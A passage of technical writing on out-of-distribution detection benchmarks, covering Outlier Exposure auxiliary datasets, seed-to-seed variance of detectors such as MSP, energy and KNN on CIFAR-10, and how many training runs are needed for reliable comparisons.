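Outlier Exposure doesn't always need auxiliary images that resemble the outliers it will be tested on. For a network trained to read house numbers, using natural photographs as auxiliary images cut the share of house numbers wrongly flagged from 11.4% to 0.3% when the task was to detect icons and emojis. The number of different subjects matters more than the number of images. A CIFAR-10 network's average AUPR was 78.5% with auxiliary images from 10 CIFAR-100 classes, 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. Cutting the large auxiliary collection to 50,000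 images made almost no difference.

But the benefit can disappear when the test images are close to the ID data. Hendrycks's group trained a network on the 365 kinds of place in Places365, with images from about 22,000 ImageNet classes as outliers. On a test of 69 other kinds of place, its reversed FPR95 went from 87.3% to 87.5%. The CIFAR-100 network likewise gained almost nothing on CIFAR-10. These results could mean either that the outlier images didn't cover the right subjects or that the test images were too much like the ID images for the network to separate them without losing accuracy.

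The makers of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it, for what Lei and colleagues describe as ethical reasons. Lei and colleagues instead use 300K RandomImages, a cleaned subset that Hendrycks's group prepared. The smaller size is probably not a serious loss, because the number of images mattered little in the original experiments. A larger problem is that researchers now use several different replacements. OpenOOD uses TIN-597, from ImageNet, and Shen's group used Tiny ImageNet. Two papers can therefore both report "Outlier Exposure" results on CIFAR-10 even though their training images overlap with the test sets to very different degrees.

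### Same accuracy, different detector

Random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the images, usually change a network's classification accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (2023), show that these choices can change detection performance by far more.

They trained ten ResNets on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines all these choices. Accuracy was 92.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. They then tested seven detectors on each network. The table gives the AUROCs of five of them as mean ± standard deviation, and the range of ranks among the seven, where 1 is best:

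| Detector | SVHN (%) | Rank on SVHN | CIFAR-100 (%) | Rank on CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 85.8 ± 1.1 | 1 to 3 | 85.9 ± 0.4 | 3 |
| Largest logit | 84.4 ± 1.5 | 1 to 5 | 87.7 ± 0.4 | 2 |
| Energy | 84.3 ± 1.5 | 2 to 6 | 87.8 ± 0.4 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.3 ± 6.3 | 4 to 7 | 63.9 ± 6.8 | 4 to 6 |
| KNN | 76.8 ± 14.9 | 1 to 7 | 64.3 ± 7.7 | 4 to 7 |

On SVHN, KNN was the best detector on one network and the worst on another, and its highest and lowest AUROCs were 50 points apart. Someone who trained only one network could have found either result. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the top three detectors stayed in the same order on every network. SVHN is an easy test for many detectors, but its results were unusually unstable, at least with these networks.

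Changing how CIFAR-10 was divided into training and test images had a similar effect. Over ten random splits, accuracy varied by only 0.2 points, but four detectors ranked first on SVHN at least once. On CIFAR-100, the energy score ranked first every time.

Sampling different OOD images had little effect on AUROC. When Szyc's group drew 10,000 OOD images at random 100 times, the AUROCs for one network stayed within about a point of each other. A confidence interval that reflects only the number of test images will therefore be misleadingly narrow, because it leaves out the much larger effect of retraining the network.

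Their explanation is that training determines only what classification needs. Two networks can classify images the same way while arranging the features within each class quite differently. The MSP and the energy score depend on the logits, which training controls directly. KNN and the Mahalanobis score depend on how the features are distributed, which in these ResNets must be estimated from 5,000 images per class in about 2,000 dimensions. But logit scores aren't always stable. In a similar test with a language model that classified news articles, the MSP's AUROC varied by 36 points across eight seeds.

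How much KNN's score varies between networks also depends on how they are trained. Lei and colleagues, using five Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, report an average AUROC of 94.5% for KNN over six OOD sets, with a spread of 0.4 points. If KNN had varied on just one of those sets as much as it did on SVHN in Szyc's experiment, the average would have varied by about 2.5 points. KNN can therefore be consistent across networks, but a result from one network doesn't show whether it is consistent for a given training procedure.

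Other details that papers often leave out can matter as much as the seed. Szyc's group compared three public versions of roughly the same ResNet, and the largest-logit detector's AUROC on SVHN ranged from 70.1% to 89.0%. In another comparison, they trained with MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, and the energy score's AUROC on SVHN fell to 29.1% while the MSP's stayed at 88.6%.

The baseline can vary enough to hide whether a method is useful. In the Outlier Exposure paper, the MSP's average reversed FPR95 was 34.9%, 49.3% and 32.3% for CIFAR-10 networks from three different training programs. The second program came from a method that adds a separate confidence output to the network. That method reduced the rate from 49.3% to 38.7%, which is still worse than the 34.9% that the MSP alone achieved on the first network.

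### How many runs a comparison needs

Szyc and colleagues recommend training several networks and reporting confidence intervals, but don't say how many networks. The answer depends on how much the results vary and how small a difference matters. Suppose that two methods each need their own trained networks, and that both have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points between runs. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ points at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs roughly

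$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs. With the MSP's standard deviation of 1.1 points on SVHN, a one-point difference needs about 20 runs per method. With the Mahalanobis score's 6.3 points, a five-point difference needs about 25 runs, and a one-point difference more than 600. On CIFAR-100, where the logit-based detectors vary by only 0.4 points, four or five runs are enough to find a one-point difference.

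The standard deviation must also be estimated from the runs, and a few runs give a poor estimate. If the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.5 to 6 times the measured one after three runs, 0.6 to 2.9 times after five, and 0.7 to 1.8 times after ten. Three runs, the number used in OpenOOD and in Tajwar's study, are enough to reveal a very unstable detector but not to rank detectors with similar scores. Ten is a sensible default for CIFAR, where a run can take less than half an hour. A paper should report the individual results or at least the standard deviation.

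MVOL, a method from Lei's group, changes how Outlier Exposure treats outliers that resemble a trained class. Its average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 is 3.3 ± 0.2%, compared with 4.1 ± 0.2% for the closest version of Outlier Exposure. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the five runs, the gap is more than six times its standard error and almost certainly real. On CIFAR-100 the gap is larger, 43.0 ± 0.9% against 46.2 ± 3.5%, but it is only twice its standard error, which is too little to rule out chance with five runs.

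Two detectors that work on an already trained network can be compared more efficiently, because researchers can run both on the same networks and look at the difference on each one. This cancels much of the variation between networks. In Szyc's ten runs on CIFAR-100, the energy score and the largest logit both had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and their averages differed by only 0.03, too little to separate them on those figures alone. However, the energy score came first and the largest logit second on all ten networks. If the two were equally good, the energy score would beat the largest logit on all ten about once in a thousand times. The difference is therefore real, but far too small to matter when choosing between them.
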